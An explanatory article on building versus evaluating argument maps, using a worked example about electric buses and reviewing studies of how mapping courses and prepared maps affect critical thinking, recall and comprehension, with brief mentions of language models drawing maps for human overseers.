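# Building an argument map versus evaluating one made by someone else

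## What is an argument map, and how does building one differ from evaluating one?

An argument map is a diagram of the reasons for and against a claim. Each box holds a claim, and arrows show which claims support or oppose others. Teachers of critical thinking use argument maps to train students to analyse arguments, usually with software that lets students type claims into boxes and move them around. More recently, AI researchers have begun using language models to draw the maps, so that people can examine the reasoning behind a model's answer.

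The arrows in an argument map show only support and opposition, whereas a mind map records any association between ideas. In *Using Computer-Aided Argument Mapping to Teach Reasoning*, a guide for teachers, Davies, Barnett and van Gelder trace the technique to the logician Richard Whately in the 1820s, whose notation few people took up. John Henry Wigmore mapped legal reasoning early in the twentieth century, and in 1950 Monroe Beardsley set what became the standard form, a diagram of numbers with a key beside it. In 1973 Stephen Thomas added premises that support a conclusion only in combination, which made room on the diagram for unstated premises. From the 1990s, software put the claims themselves into the boxes.

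### The parts of a map

The main claim sits at the top of the map, and everything else supports or opposes it. A reason is a claim, or a set of claims, offered in support of another. Claims that support a conclusion only when taken together are co-premises, and Davies and colleagues teach their "Golden Rule" that every argument has at least two of them. An inference is the step from the reasons to what they support, and it appears on the map as an arrow, not a box. An objection is a claim offered against another claim or against an inference, and it can have its own reasons and objections.

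Davies and colleagues ask for each box to contain one complete declarative sentence, precise enough to be true or false, with no "because" or "therefore", since those words signal an inference, which the map should show with an arrow. Each line of reasoning should ideally end at a source that readers will accept without further argument, such as statistics or an expert's opinion. Carrington, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *The effectiveness of a single intervention of computer-aided argument mapping*, call these endpoints "basis boxes".

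### From a letter to a map

Suppose a resident writes to the local paper:

> Electric buses cost less over ten years. Just look at the fuel-cost trial in the next town! So the town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones this year. Yes, I know the depot can't charge the fleet before next year. But anyone can see which way things are going.

A map of the letter might look like this:

```
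MAIN CLAIM
The town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones this year.

  REASON (A and B together)
    A.  Electric buses cost less over ten years.
          EVIDENCE for A: a fuel-cost trial in a neighbouring town.
    B. [The town should buy what costs least over ten years.]

  OBJECTION to the main claim
    C.  The depot cannot charge the fleet before next year.
```

The letter's five sentences do not correspond one-to-one with the map's five boxes. The map leaves out the last sentence because it gives no reason for anything. Box B holds a claim that the resident never wrote, which is usually shown by square brackets.

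### What the builder has to decide

The builder has to identify the **main claim**. Davies and colleagues tell students to ask "What's the point?" of a passage. In the bus letter, the word "So" marks the main claim, but often no word does. One of their examples is a lender's advertising slogan whose conclusion, that the reader should borrow from that lender, is never stated. Even with the bus letter, the builder has a choice about how to word the claim. If the builder shortens it to "The town should replace its diesel buses with electric ones", the point about the depot hardly counts against it any more.

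The test for whether two claims belong together is whether the conclusion could still follow if one of them were missing or false. Without B, the lower cost of electric buses gives the town no reason to do anything, and without A, the purchasing rule in B has nothing to apply to. So A and B are co-premises, and refuting either one defeats the whole reason. If they were independent reasons, the second would survive the loss of the first. The test is not always so clear. In an example about a holiday in Rome, Davies and colleagues link two claims ("it will enable us to visit your relatives" and "this is something we really need to do") although the first could support the trip without the second.

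The builder also has to decide which claims support which others. The trial, for example, is evidence about A, not a separate reason for buying buses.

Two rules help identify unstated premises. Under the "Rabbit Rule", every term in the conclusion must appear in a premise. Under the "Holding Hands Rule", every term that appears in one premise but not in the conclusion must appear in another premise. In the bus argument, the main claim contains "should" and A does not, so a missing premise must supply it. A also contains "over ten years", which is absent from the main claim and so must appear in another premise. Together, these requirements more or less determine B, at least if diesel and electric are the only options.

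The cost argument also fails a strict application of the Rabbit Rule, because neither co-premise contains "this year". It supports replacing the buses at some point, but not necessarily now. The Golden Rule also applies one level down, because a trial of fuel costs bears on total cost only when combined with a claim about what the buses cost to buy and maintain. The map above omits that claim, though another builder might reasonably have included it.

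The resident mentioned the depot, so the builder only has to decide where that objection goes. It opposes the main claim, specifically the words "this year". It doesn't challenge A or B, so a reader could accept the whole cost argument and still reject the main claim. Someone mapping their own argument has to think of the objection first, and neither rule helps with that, because both work from terms already on the page.

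### What is left for the reader of a prepared map

A councillor who receives the finished map without having seen the letter is working with a prepared map. Someone else has already chosen the main claim, grouped the co-premises, written out the unstated premise and placed the objection. Her task is to evaluate the map by judging whether the claims are true, whether they support what they are supposed to support, and what is missing.

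The map helps her with much of this, because she can check each box and arrow in turn, and if she rejects B she can see at once that the reason fails. This is a large part of Davies and colleagues' case for maps over prose, where the consequences of giving up one premise are much harder to follow.

Judging what is missing is a different kind of task. A map without the depot would look just as finished, so to notice the gap, the councillor has to ask what reasons there could be against buying the buses this year. A builder has to ask the same question. Thorough evaluation therefore includes some of the work of building, but a reader can go through a prepared map without doing that work.

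When a language model draws the map, its instructions determine how it makes these decisions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, built a system that gives GPT-5.4 a question and an answer and has it produce a map leading to that answer. Their printed instructions require the model to put one claim in each box, classify it as a premise, sub-conclusion or conclusion, draw arrows for support and objection, and use as few boxes as the reasoning allows. The instructions for an earlier prototype made implied premises optional. Every premise also gets its own arrow, so the finished map does not group co-premises. A and B would therefore look like two independent reasons for electric buses, and a reader who rejected B might think A still gave some support. Users can expand and collapse branches but cannot edit them. Wang and colleagues suggest editable maps for future work.

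### Tasks between building and reading

Building and evaluating are not the only two possibilities. The bus example gives at least five tasks, in rough order of how much the person has to contribute:

| Task | What the person starts with | What the person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping one's own argument | The question of whether to buy electric buses | All the claims, arrows and objections |
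| Mapping another's text | The resident's letter | The main claim's place, the grouping, the unstated claims |
| Completing a partial map | The map with box B empty | The missing claim, in a spot somebody else has marked |
| Evaluating a prepared map | The whole map | Judgments of truth, support and what is missing |
| Merely reading a prepared map | The whole map | Attention |

*Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015) reports that mapping an argument from someone else's text is the most common exercise in mapping courses, and that it can be surprisingly difficult even for philosophers. Students also map their own arguments, often before writing an essay, and in some exercises they turn a map into fluent prose.

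Real courses mix building and evaluating. In two business classes at the University of Melbourne studied by Carrington and colleagues, students presented their own maps and commented on the strengths and flaws of other students' maps, discussing ten or eleven maps in total. The researchers expected commenting to build mapping skill and preparing a map to let students test their own understanding of the material. A gain at the end of such a course reflects the combination of tasks, so crediting it to building alone would require further evidence.

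Software can divide the work in other ways. With *IntelliProof* (2025), a tool for analysing argumentative essays, the user builds the map by entering, classifying and connecting the claims, and a language model evaluates it by rating the connections and looking for fallacies. *GroundWork* (2026), which is nearer the middle of the table, describes a graph of arguments extracted from a set of documents that both a human analyst and a language model can refer to. A second layer records the analysis as it is constructed and revised.

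### Lasting skill and success on the argument at hand

Asking whether maps "work" conflates two outcomes, either of which can happen without the other. The first is success on the argument at hand, as when the councillor reaches the right verdict on the buses with the map in front of her. The second is a lasting gain in skill, as when she is better at judging an argument about the library a year later, without a map.

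This distinction is established in research on learning. In *Cognitive Effects With and Of Computer Technology*, Salomon separates effects *with* a computer, which are improvements in performance while a person is using it, from effects *of* a computer, which remain with the person afterwards and carry over to other tasks. *Learning versus performance* (2015), a research review, reports that performance during training is often an unreliable guide to long-term learning. Van Gelder makes the same distinction for argument mapping. He suggests that mapping software may help with the current task by making up for weaknesses in unaided thinking, and that working with maps may also leave learners with mental templates for the structure of arguments, which would help them later. He notes that little research has tested these possible mechanisms.

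Researchers test for lasting skill by measuring transfer, which is better performance on new material after they take away the diagram or tool. For example, a student who has mapped the bus letter shows transfer if they can then find the unstated premise in a newspaper column about hospitals without a map of it.

Studies in this field usually report results as effect sizes. An effect size (written *d* or *g*) is the difference between groups, or between pre-tests and post-tests, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation on a test is 5 points, a gain of 4 points is an effect size of 0.8. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Van Gelder puts the average gain from pre-test to post-test in the most intensive mapping courses at 0.85.

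That figure comes from students who spent a semester building maps and then took a general test of critical thinking. A recent proposal from AI research instead concerns overseers, people who must decide whether to accept an AI system's answer or reasoning. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI systems set out their reasoning as graphs of arguments that people can inspect, challenge and revise. In its medical example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition the drug treats. The physician overseeing the system adds that this patient has a contraindication, which the graph lacks, and the system recalculates, possibly reversing its advice. She is mostly evaluating, but adding the contraindication is a small piece of building, and it depends on her noticing that something was missing.

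We therefore cannot assume that the course results apply to her. The students built maps and were tested afterwards on new material, while she mostly evaluates maps and has to be right about this patient. Even if building maps greatly improves people's skill, she may do no better with a map than with a page of prose. A map might also help her a good deal today and teach her nothing, which a hospital might find acceptable as long as it keeps receiving maps from a reliable author.

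Vasileiou and colleagues say it is still unknown whether inspecting and correcting a system's arguments takes longer than working without the system, whether the resulting decisions contain fewer errors, and how easily people can find the mistakes. These questions are about the argument at hand, so researchers can't answer them with end-of-semester scores on a critical thinking test.

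## How large are the critical-thinking gains, and do they come from building maps?

The best-known gains come from the University of Melbourne, where the Reason! Project developed a critical-thinking course around argument mapping in the late 1990s. Mapping courses there and elsewhere have produced gains of about 0.2 to 0.9 standard deviations. It is harder to establish whether students improved because they built maps, since they also practised for hours and got feedback, often from teachers who were very good at analysing arguments.

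### The Melbourne courses

In *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*, van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004) report two studies of university students in Melbourne. They tested whether people become expert reasoners through "deliberate practice", which the psychologist Anders Ericsson had proposed as the route to expertise in many other fields. Practice is deliberate when students are trying to improve, the exercises gradually get harder, and students find out whether they got each one right. The Melbourne students practised this way for twelve weeks, mainly by mapping arguments in Reason!Able, a program the project had developed for the purpose.

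The students took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test at the beginning and end of the semester. Their scores rose by about 20%, which van Gelder converts to an effect size of about 0.87 standard deviations. The test has 34 multiple-choice questions. Butchart, Forster and colleagues (2009), who used it at Monash University for *Improving critical thinking using web based argument mapping exercises with automated feedback*, put the standard deviation at 4.45 questions, so a gain of 0.87 standard deviations is nearly four more correct answers.

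The test doesn't resemble the coursework. Twardy describes a typical question in *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*. Students read that when Mark is late for dinner, both Susan and Andrew eat out, and then pick the statement that must be true. The questions include no maps, so an improvement counts as transfer. Twardy also cites *Reason! Project Studies, 1999-2002* (Donohue, van Gelder and colleagues, 2002) as evidence that the Melbourne approach did well on independently assessed essays and on a second standard test.

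Students taking the California test judge arguments and draw conclusions from information that someone else has written, without building anything themselves. So if building maps did cause the gain, it made students better at something close to evaluation, even when they had no map in front of them.

When the Monash philosophers compared their teaching with Melbourne's, the Melbourne students improved far more. Twardy was sceptical at first and suspected a "founder effect", because van Gelder had developed the method, the software and the course materials, and had been the only person teaching with them. Twardy therefore took over the lectures in a first-year course of about 135 students. He was new to teaching and to the curriculum, and he describes the first half of his course as poorly taught. His students still gained 0.72, compared with an average of about 0.8 under van Gelder.

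One lecturer's enthusiasm is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain. But van Gelder still ran two of the nine tutorial groups and the students used his software, so the test wasn't fully independent of him.

### How much would students have improved anyway?

Students' critical thinking improves a little over a semester at college without any special course. To estimate what mapping adds, van Gelder pooled 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester mapping courses in Australia, Europe and the United States, giving larger studies more weight. Many of the studies were unpublished. The average gain was about 0.7, and 0.85 in the 15 courses he classed as high-intensity.

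He then took two figures from other researchers' pooled analyses. A semester at college produces a gain of about 0.11, and college teaching in critical thinking of all kinds has an average effect of 0.34. The arithmetic looks like this:

| | All 26 studies | 15 high-intensity studies |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| After subtracting a semester at college (0.11) | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Average gain minus the figure for critical-thinking teaching in general (0.34) | 0.36 | 0.51 |

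Van Gelder does the first subtraction himself and rounds the results to 0.6 and 0.7. He compares his figures with the 0.34 but doesn't subtract it. The last row needs some caution because his chapter doesn't explain whether the 0.34 is a before-and-after gain or a difference from a control group. Only a before-and-after gain includes the improvement that students would have made anyway. If the 0.34 is a difference from a control group, it should be compared with 0.59, and the advantage of mapping over other critical-thinking courses would fall from 0.36 to 0.25. Van Gelder also allows that some other particular form of teaching might work as well as mapping.

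The 0.11 is uncertain too. It roughly agrees with a result Butchart and colleagues cite from California State University at Fullerton, where students in an introductory philosophy course gained 0.14 on the same test. But Twardy expects a first-year student to gain between 0.17 and 0.34 in a semester. Students who choose a critical-thinking course may also differ from the average student, in which case no figure taken from other students will be quite right for them.

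### A gain of 0.81, with and without a control group

Dwyer (2011) used a control group, so the comparison figure is measured rather than borrowed. *The Evaluation of Argument Mapping as a Learning Tool*, a doctoral thesis from Galway, Ireland, compared 43 first-year psychology students who took a six-week online course taught through argument maps with 31 who did not. Both groups took the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment before and after the course. The test asks for written answers about everyday situations and also includes more specific questions.

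| | Score before | Score after | Gain in points | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping course | 96.4 | 108.4 | 11.9 | 0.81 |
| No course | 87.6 | 98.6 | 11.0 | 0.55 |

The students who took no course gained almost as many points as those who took it, and the difference between the two gains was nowhere near statistical significance. Without that comparison, the first row would make the course look about as good as Melbourne's. The effect sizes are further apart than the points because the control group's initial scores were much more spread out. Dwyer suggests that the controls may have improved because they were in their first year of college or had seen the test before.

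Dwyer emphasises that the mapping students scored significantly higher than the controls at the end. However, they started about nine points ahead and finished about ten points ahead. Although the initial gap was not statistically significant, it accounts for most of the final one.

The result was better for argument analysis, one of the test's five subscales. The mapping students' scores rose from 22.7 to 24.3 while the controls' fell from 22.0 to 21.0, a significant difference in change. The course may well have taught students to analyse arguments, which they had practised, without doing much for the other skills on the test. This interpretation is tentative because it rests on one significant result among several subscales, and only 74 of the 247 students who had expressed interest completed both tests.

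Van Gelder's pool includes work by Dwyer and his supervisors. The pool averages before-and-after gains, so a control group's improvement doesn't affect the average.

Most of the scores in these studies come from the last week or two of a course, so they are weak evidence of a lasting gain. In a separate classroom study, Dwyer tested students again six months later on reflective judgment, which is roughly how well people reason about questions that have no certain answer. He found no significant differences between trained and untrained students, but only 40 people remained in the study by then, too few to show whether the training had a lasting effect.

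### Practice, feedback and motivation

Even with a good control group, comparing a mapping course with no course can only show that the course works as a whole. Students in the Melbourne course mapped texts and some arguments of their own, and courses of this type also had students turn maps back into prose. The software logged an average of ten hours of mapping per student over the semester. In Twardy's version, each of the four modules had practice exercises with answers, six homework problems and an exam. The homework for one module was supposed to take five to ten hours, though van Gelder doubted that students spent nearly that long.

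Feedback took up much of the staff's time. Twardy's tutors could mark only two of the six homework problems, chosen more or less at random, but they returned them within a few days so that students could learn from them before the exam. Twardy thought feedback was the bottleneck in the course. He predicted that gains would exceed one standard deviation if students quickly got feedback on marked work every week.

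Differences in effort could explain part of the gap between the universities. In the 2004 Melbourne studies, students had a reason to try hard because the better of their two test scores counted for 5% of their mark in the subject. At Monash the scores didn't count. Van Gelder points out that if students stop trying at the end of the semester, the measured gain will be too small.

A before-and-after study cannot separate these influences, because they all act on the same students between the same two tests. The Monash researchers came closer. From 2004 to 2006, Butchart and colleagues taught one critical-thinking course in five versions, keeping the content as similar as they could:

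| Version of the course | Students | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping with automated feedback | 43 | 0.45 | 0.16 to 0.74 |
| Mapping in Reason!Able, no automated feedback | 41 | 0.22 | −0.04 to 0.48 |
| Standard course | 65 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.39 |
| Peer Instruction | 40 | 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.65 |
| Exercises in open-minded thinking | 49 | 0.14 | (see below) |

In the version with automated feedback, students highlighted part of a short text and labelled it as the conclusion, a premise or a co-premise. If they were right, the software added a box to the map and displayed a green tick. If they were wrong, they got a red cross. Peer Instruction involved no special mapping exercises. The lecturer would stop to ask a multiple-choice question, and when the class disagreed, students spent a minute or two trying to convince a neighbour before voting again. The open-minded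 thinking exercises had students look for evidence against their own views. (The published interval for that version is 0.14 plus or minus 0.74, which is probably a misprint, since the same students' percentage gains had an ordinary amount of spread.)

Students who built maps in Reason!Able gained hardly more than students in the standard course, which suggests that building maps isn't enough on its own. Students taught with Peer Instruction gained nearly as much as those in the best mapping version. But these were different students in different semesters, and the confidence intervals overlap so much that chance could explain the ranking. Butchart and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about cause. Students without automated feedback could also still get feedback from the tutors in the room.

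Butchart and colleagues got a gain of 0.22 with Reason!Able, while Melbourne got gains of about 0.8 with the same program. To explain why their automated version also fell short of Melbourne's results, Butchart and colleagues point out that Reason!Able is more flexible, and that Melbourne students worked in pairs and practised for ten hours rather than five to seven. Their own result with Reason!Able makes flexibility alone an unlikely explanation. Practice time, working in pairs, effort on the test and the Melbourne staff's longer experience with the method all remain possible.

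The automated software also did some of the map-building for students. They selected from sentences already on the page, chose any unstated premise from a list, and had to start with the conclusion and work down. This task is somewhere between mapping a text and completing a partial map. Students using the software gained at least as much as those who could build freely, so the Monash results give no sign that students needed to make every decision themselves.

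Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a 12-week undergraduate seminar that again combined mapping with close supervision. Students analysed excerpts from contemporary philosophy papers, completed sets of mapping problems, and received individual feedback every week. They improved substantially more than comparison students on the Logical Reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. This result supports the claim that mapping courses improve performance on unfamiliar arguments, and the comparison group makes it better evidence than a before-and-after gain alone. But the study was a quasi-experiment, in which the researchers did not assign students to groups at random, and the seminar's weekly feedback or philosophy reading could also have helped.

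### Maps compared with outlines

Dwyer's classroom study held more of these things constant. He taught two versions of a six-week, twelve-hour course, with the same content, the same recorded voiceover and equivalent exercises. One used argument maps and the other used hierarchical outlines, which are indented lists with reasons and objections beneath the claims they bear on. Dwyer randomly allocated 101 volunteers to the two versions. The control group was 33 other students who had wanted to take the course but had timetable clashes, so comparisons with that group were not randomized. Across the three groups, 81 people completed the study.

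On the California test, the three groups did not differ significantly overall after Dwyer adjusted for their starting scores. Both trained groups did better than the controls on inductive reasoning. The map group got 59% correct, the outline group 58% and the controls, who took no course, 50%. On analysis, the outline group got 72%, the map group 67% and the controls 58%. The outline group's advantage over the controls was significant, and the map group's narrowly missed significance. The map and outline groups did not differ significantly.

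The study was too small to rule out a modest advantage for maps. Dwyer had calculated that he needed about 40 people in each group to detect a medium-sized effect, but he ended up about 40 people short overall. Students drew their maps on paper and received little feedback, because he wanted to treat both groups alike. He also suggests that six weeks may have been too short for maps to show their full benefit.

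The outline students were building too, so this result isn't evidence that building is unimportant. To outline the bus letter, a student has to find the main claim, decide what supports it, and put the trial under the claim about cost, but doesn't have to draw boxes and arrows. The result therefore counts against the idea that the diagram itself produces the gains. It is compatible with the idea that students learn by working out the structure of an argument, whatever form they record it in.

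### The case for building

Van Gelder's main evidence is that gains rise with the intensity of mapping. His high-intensity courses made mapping the central activity, but they also set a lot of homework and had instructors who were highly proficient at mapping. The pooled figures therefore can't separate the effect of building maps from the effects of extra practice and expert teaching.

The software logs from Melbourne are more informative because they allow comparisons between students within the same teaching programme. Van Gelder and colleagues found that students who practised for more hours tended to gain more. The correlation was 0.31, which means that about 10% of the variation in gains (0.31 squared) goes along with practice time. Motivation could explain some of this, since keen students may both practise more and learn more from the rest of the course. In Dwyer's online course,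 students who completed at least half of the 24 exercises did not improve significantly more overall than those who completed fewer. They gained more on only one subscale, problem-solving.

Twardy suspects that mapping is the key to Melbourne's success, though he admits he could be wrong. Gains stayed high when the teacher changed and when the course text changed, so he credits the method, which includes practice and carefully ordered exercises as well as maps. He discounts the practice and exercises because he expects that some traditional courses already offer about as much of both, yet produce smaller gains. He doesn't provide practice hours for those courses, so this is largely an educated guess.

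Twardy's classroom observations are more persuasive. His students' most common mistake was to draw co-premises as separate reasons. In prose, a student can put two claims next to each other without deciding how they are related, but on a map they have to choose, and the teacher can see what they chose. Twardy could write "RR" on a map that broke the Rabbit Rule and leave the student to find the missing premise. Building maps also exposed gaps in his own understanding. He took over an hour to map an argument of David Hume's that he thought he knew well, because he had never asked whether it was a chain of reasons or several parallel ones.

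But better maps don't prove better thinking. Twardy noticed that most of his students' maps had improved by about halfway through the semester, and he offers two explanations: that they understood arguments better, and that they had got used to an unfamiliar kind of diagram. The tests without maps are important because they show that students learned something besides how to draw maps, although they don't show which part of the course helped.

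Building and feedback may also depend on each other, with a student's map exposing a misunderstanding and feedback then correcting it. That would fit the Monash results, where mapping was associated with a larger gain when students got ticks and crosses, although the groups were so small that these results may not be reliable. It would also mean that someone who builds maps without feedback might learn much less than a Melbourne student did.

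But teachers can give feedback on evaluation too. Suppose a student evaluating a finished map of the bus argument accepts that a trial of fuel costs is enough to establish total cost. A teacher can correct that mistake as easily as a misplaced box. If the gains come from feedback, marked exercises in evaluating prepared maps might work as well as marked exercises in building them.

### Has anyone taught a course without the building?

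To test whether the gains come from building maps, one group of students would have to build maps while another only evaluated prepared ones, with the same hours and amount of feedback, and then everyone would be tested without maps. None of the courses described here had a group that only evaluated maps.

Dwyer's courses probably came closest. In the classroom version, six of the twelve hours went to evaluation, four to analysis and two to inference. Students judged the credibility of claims in a finished structure, struck out irrelevant ones and checked whether conclusions followed. But they also extracted arguments from texts, filled in partly completed templates and added their own objections. The trained students, with maps and outlines combined, did better than the controls on both analysis and evaluation, but neither result can be attributed to a single kind of exercise.

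Courses that centred on building maps also included some evaluation. Melbourne students regularly compared their maps with prepared model answers, but only after attempting the same argument. In about half of the Monash exercise sets, students mapped an argument and then answered a multiple-choice question about it, for example by identifying its flaw.

A course at McMaster University in Canada relied less on building maps. According to Butchart and colleagues, the software offered many multiple-choice quizzes and some simple exercises in which students dragged sentences into a map whose structure was already in place. Students gained 0.49 over 13 weeks, about the same as the 0.45 at Monash for mapping with automated feedback. This was another before-and-after comparison at a different university, so it can't show that quizzes are as good as maps. But it suggests that students can gain that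 much without building many maps from scratch.

In 2015 van Gelder wrote that nobody had run a large randomised trial comparing a mapping course with a similar course without maps. He blamed practical obstacles, such as getting a university to run two versions of a subject and assign students to them at random. Because he developed the software used at Melbourne and his pooled studies include his own, independent trials would be particularly valuable.

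More studies have appeared since then, but their designs have not improved much. *Charting the field* (2025) reviews 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education, found in a search in February 2024. Thirty-four were quasi-experiments, and 26 had fewer than 50 participants. Their results are hard to combine because they measured success in very different ways, including standard tests, course grades, essays and the maps themselves. The reviewers call for large randomised trials with standardised tests.

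The trial van Gelder describes would compare students who use maps with students who don't, so even a clear success would not show whether the students had to build the maps themselves. Testing that would also require a group that evaluates prepared maps.

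## Does reading a prepared map work better than reading prose?

Students who read an argument as a map remember more of it a few minutes later than students who read it as prose, but they don't seem to understand it any better, at least when they are new to maps. This evidence comes from psychologists at Galway, who gave students finished maps to study instead of having them build their own. Other researchers have found that people usually trace cause-and-effect connections more accurately from a diagram than from text. None of these experiments tested whether people can find the flaws in an argument.

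### Why a map might be easier to reason from

Prose presents points one after another, but arguments usually branch. A claim may have three reasons, and an objection to one of them may not appear until two pages later. The reader then has to remember that reason or look back for it, and work out how the objection bears on it. On a map, the objection appears beside the reason with an arrow between them.

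Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon gave a well-known account of this advantage in 1987, writing about diagrams in general. In their account, as Mason (2013) explains it in *Use of External Representations in Reasoning about Causality*, a diagram and a text can contain the same information but take different amounts of work to use. A diagram can put related information in one place, which reduces searching. It can also make some conclusions visible that a reader of the text would have to work out. For example, if a drawing shows one line crossing another at 30 degrees, anyone can see that the angle next to it is about 150 degrees.

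Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2013), in *An examination of the effects of argument mapping on students' memory*, apply similar reasoning to argument maps, based on cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory. Working memory can hold only a few things at a time. They argue that someone reading an argument in prose has to piece together its structure while taking in the sentences, and switching between the two uses up working memory. A map shows the structure already laid out. It also groups related claims by position and colour, and presents the argument both in words and as a spatial layout, which may give readers two ways of remembering it.

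If this account is right, maps should help most with long arguments. The bus letter has only five sentences, so a reader can keep it all in mind without a map, but few people could do that with an argument of fifty claims.

### What readers remember straight afterwards

In a study published in 2010, Dwyer and his supervisors, Michael Hogan and Ian Stewart, gave 400 students ten minutes to study arguments for and against the claim that computers can think. The arguments came from a wall map by Robert Horn, who believed people would learn more from his maps than from the same arguments in prose. Each student read the arguments as prose, as a black-and-white map, or as a map with reasons in green and objections in red. Each format came in a 30-claim and a 50-claim version. The students had attended one lecture introducing argument maps.

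The researchers then collected the material and gave two tests. Each question on the recall test showed a claim from the argument followed by "because" or "but", and students had to write in the missing reason or objection. The comprehension test listed 12 claims, and students had to say whether each one supported or opposed the main claim. Dwyer's thesis gives the average scores:

| | Recall (out of 28), 30 claims | Recall (out of 28), 50 claims | Comprehension (out of 12), 30 claims | Comprehension (out of 12), 50 claims |
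|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 6.36 | 2.76 | 7.28 | 6.45 |
| Black-and-white map | 7.60 | 4.28 | 6.86 | 6.86 |
| Colour map | 7.87 | 5.13 | 6.47 | 6.74 |

Students who read maps remembered more than students who read prose, though nobody remembered much. The advantage was 0.34 standard deviations for colour maps and 0.28 for black-and-white maps, and the two kinds of map did not differ significantly. Comprehension did not differ significantly among the groups. The average comprehension score was 6.78 out of 12, and a student who guessed every answer would average 6.

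The first experiment in the 2013 paper produced the same pattern with 131 students, who studied the 30-claim version either in a lecture hall or alone in a booth. Average recall was higher with a map than with prose, at 7.97 versus 5.80 in the lecture hall and 6.18 versus 4.29 in the booths. The difference was half a standard deviation or slightly more in both settings. Comprehension was lower with a map, at 6.58 versus 7.08 in the lecture hall and 6.54 versus 7.44 in the booths. That difference was not significant, but there was no sign that maps improved comprehension.

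Part of the recall advantage may come from the form of the test. Dwyer and colleagues describe a kind of map whose arrows have labels such as "because" and "but". A test question would therefore look rather like part of the map with one box left empty, which could make it easier for students who had studied the map.

### Why comprehension might not improve

Dwyer and colleagues suggest that students who knew a test was coming may have spent their ten minutes memorising. Putting each claim in its own box could make the claims easier to memorise, even for a reader who hasn't worked out how they are related.

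The comprehension questions are also harder than they sound. Suppose the map of the bus argument included a reply to the depot objection, that a neighbouring depot can charge the fleet until next year. The map shows directly that the reply opposes the objection, but the reader has to infer that it therefore supports buying the buses. A student who remembers only that the box contained an objection could easily mistake it for a reason against buying them.

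The test may have been too hard for beginners with ten minutes to study. It did pick up some real differences between students, because those who were better at verbal reasoning scored higher. But the average scores were so close to guessing that the results are only weak evidence that maps never help comprehension.

Dwyer and colleagues also note that their students had been reading prose all their lives but had only just met argument maps, and they suspect that more training would help. In *Effectiveness of Computer-Assisted Argument Mapping for Comprehension, Recall, and Retention*, Eftekhari and Sotoudehnama (2018) gave students more training. Over 12 sessions, they taught argument mapping to 120 Iranian undergraduates studying English, half on computers and half on paper. At the end, all the students read a map for 15 minutes and took recall and comprehension tests, then a retention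 test within two weeks. The computer group did better on all three.

This result suggests that how people learn mapping can affect what they get out of a map, including how well they understand it. But everyone in the study had the training and read a map. Without a group that read prose, Eftekhari and Sotoudehnama could not test whether trained readers understand an argument better from a map than from prose.

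### A week later

In their second experiment, Dwyer and colleagues changed the topic to whether aggression has biological causes and gave 286 students 15 minutes to study. The students took a recall test immediately, and 199 of them took it again a week later. These are the average scores out of 24:

| | Prose, same day | Map, same day | Prose, a week later | Map, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
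| 30 claims | 7.76 | 10.83 | 6.28 | 7.58 |
| 50 claims | 5.26 | 6.47 | 3.94 | 4.05 |

Map readers scored clearly higher than prose readers on the day, but the difference was no longer significant a week later. The researchers had expected a memory stored both in words and as a layout to fade more slowly, but the map readers' scores, which had started higher, fell further.

The figures for the long map a week later are the least reliable, because only 41 of the 77 students who had read it came back, compared with 56 of the 81 who had read the long text. The students who returned may not have been typical of their groups.

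Students remembered less from the 50-claim map than from the 30-claim map, but the same was true of prose. They had more to learn in the same time, and the test still had only 12 questions. More importantly, the advantage of maps did not grow with the length of the argument, although the cognitive load account had led the researchers to expect that it would. When tested the same day, map readers led prose readers by about 3.1 points with the short argument and 1.2 with the long one. The difference between those leads was not significant, and the 2010 study also found no sign that maps helped more with long arguments. Dwyer and colleagues conclude that people can take in only so many claims in a short time, whatever the format. A 50-claim map may make the structure easier to find and still contain far more than its reader can absorb.

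### Filling in part of a map

The third experiment compared three ways of working on a prose text, though it can be mistaken for a test of building against reading. All 136 students received a text with 30 claims about a United States Supreme Court decision upholding the individual's right to bear arms. They read it for five minutes and then had 20 minutes to work on it. Some filled in 12 empty boxes in a map, others filled in 12 empty lines in an outline, and the rest wrote a summary on a blank page.

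Average recall immediately afterwards was 9.42 out of 24 for the map group, 7.76 for the outline group and 4.84 for the group that wrote summaries. The map and outline groups both recalled significantly more than the summary group but did not differ significantly from each other.

Dwyer and colleagues call the map task "construction", but the students completed a partial map. Someone else had already placed 18 of the claims and marked where the other 12 should go. No group simply read a prepared map, so the experiment can't show whether filling in the boxes helped more than reading them would have. The 9.42 also isn't comparable to the 10.83 that students scored after reading a short map in the second experiment, because the topics and study times differed.

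The comparison with summaries also doesn't isolate the effect of activity. Students in the map and outline groups received most of the structure ready-made, while those writing summaries had to find it. The researchers also excluded anyone who had entered fewer than four claims. This may have removed more students from the summary group, since it was the smallest in the analysis, with 37 students against 51 and 48 in the other two.

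People scored similarly with maps and outlines, as they did in Dwyer's training course. Both formats show the argument's hierarchy, which may be what helps. If so, an overseer might do as well with a good outline as with a map. This is only a guess, because these experiments did not compare reading a map with reading an outline.

### Remembering an argument and judging it

On a recall test like the Galway one, students get credit for reproducing what was in the argument, so they earn as much for remembering a bad reason as a good one. The councillor could remember every box and arrow in the bus map without asking whether the fuel-cost trial is good enough evidence about total cost. The councillor would still score higher than a colleague who forgot where the trial took place but noticed that it left out the price of the buses.

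Memory matters for judgement in some situations. A councillor who reads a report on Monday and votes on Friday will rely partly on what she remembers, and she can't weigh an objection she has forgotten. In the 2010 study, students who recalled more tended to be better at sorting claims into those for and those against, with a correlation of 0.31. But students who were good at verbal reasoning tended to do well on both tests, which could account for some of the correlation. Changing the format from prose to a map improved recall but not sorting.

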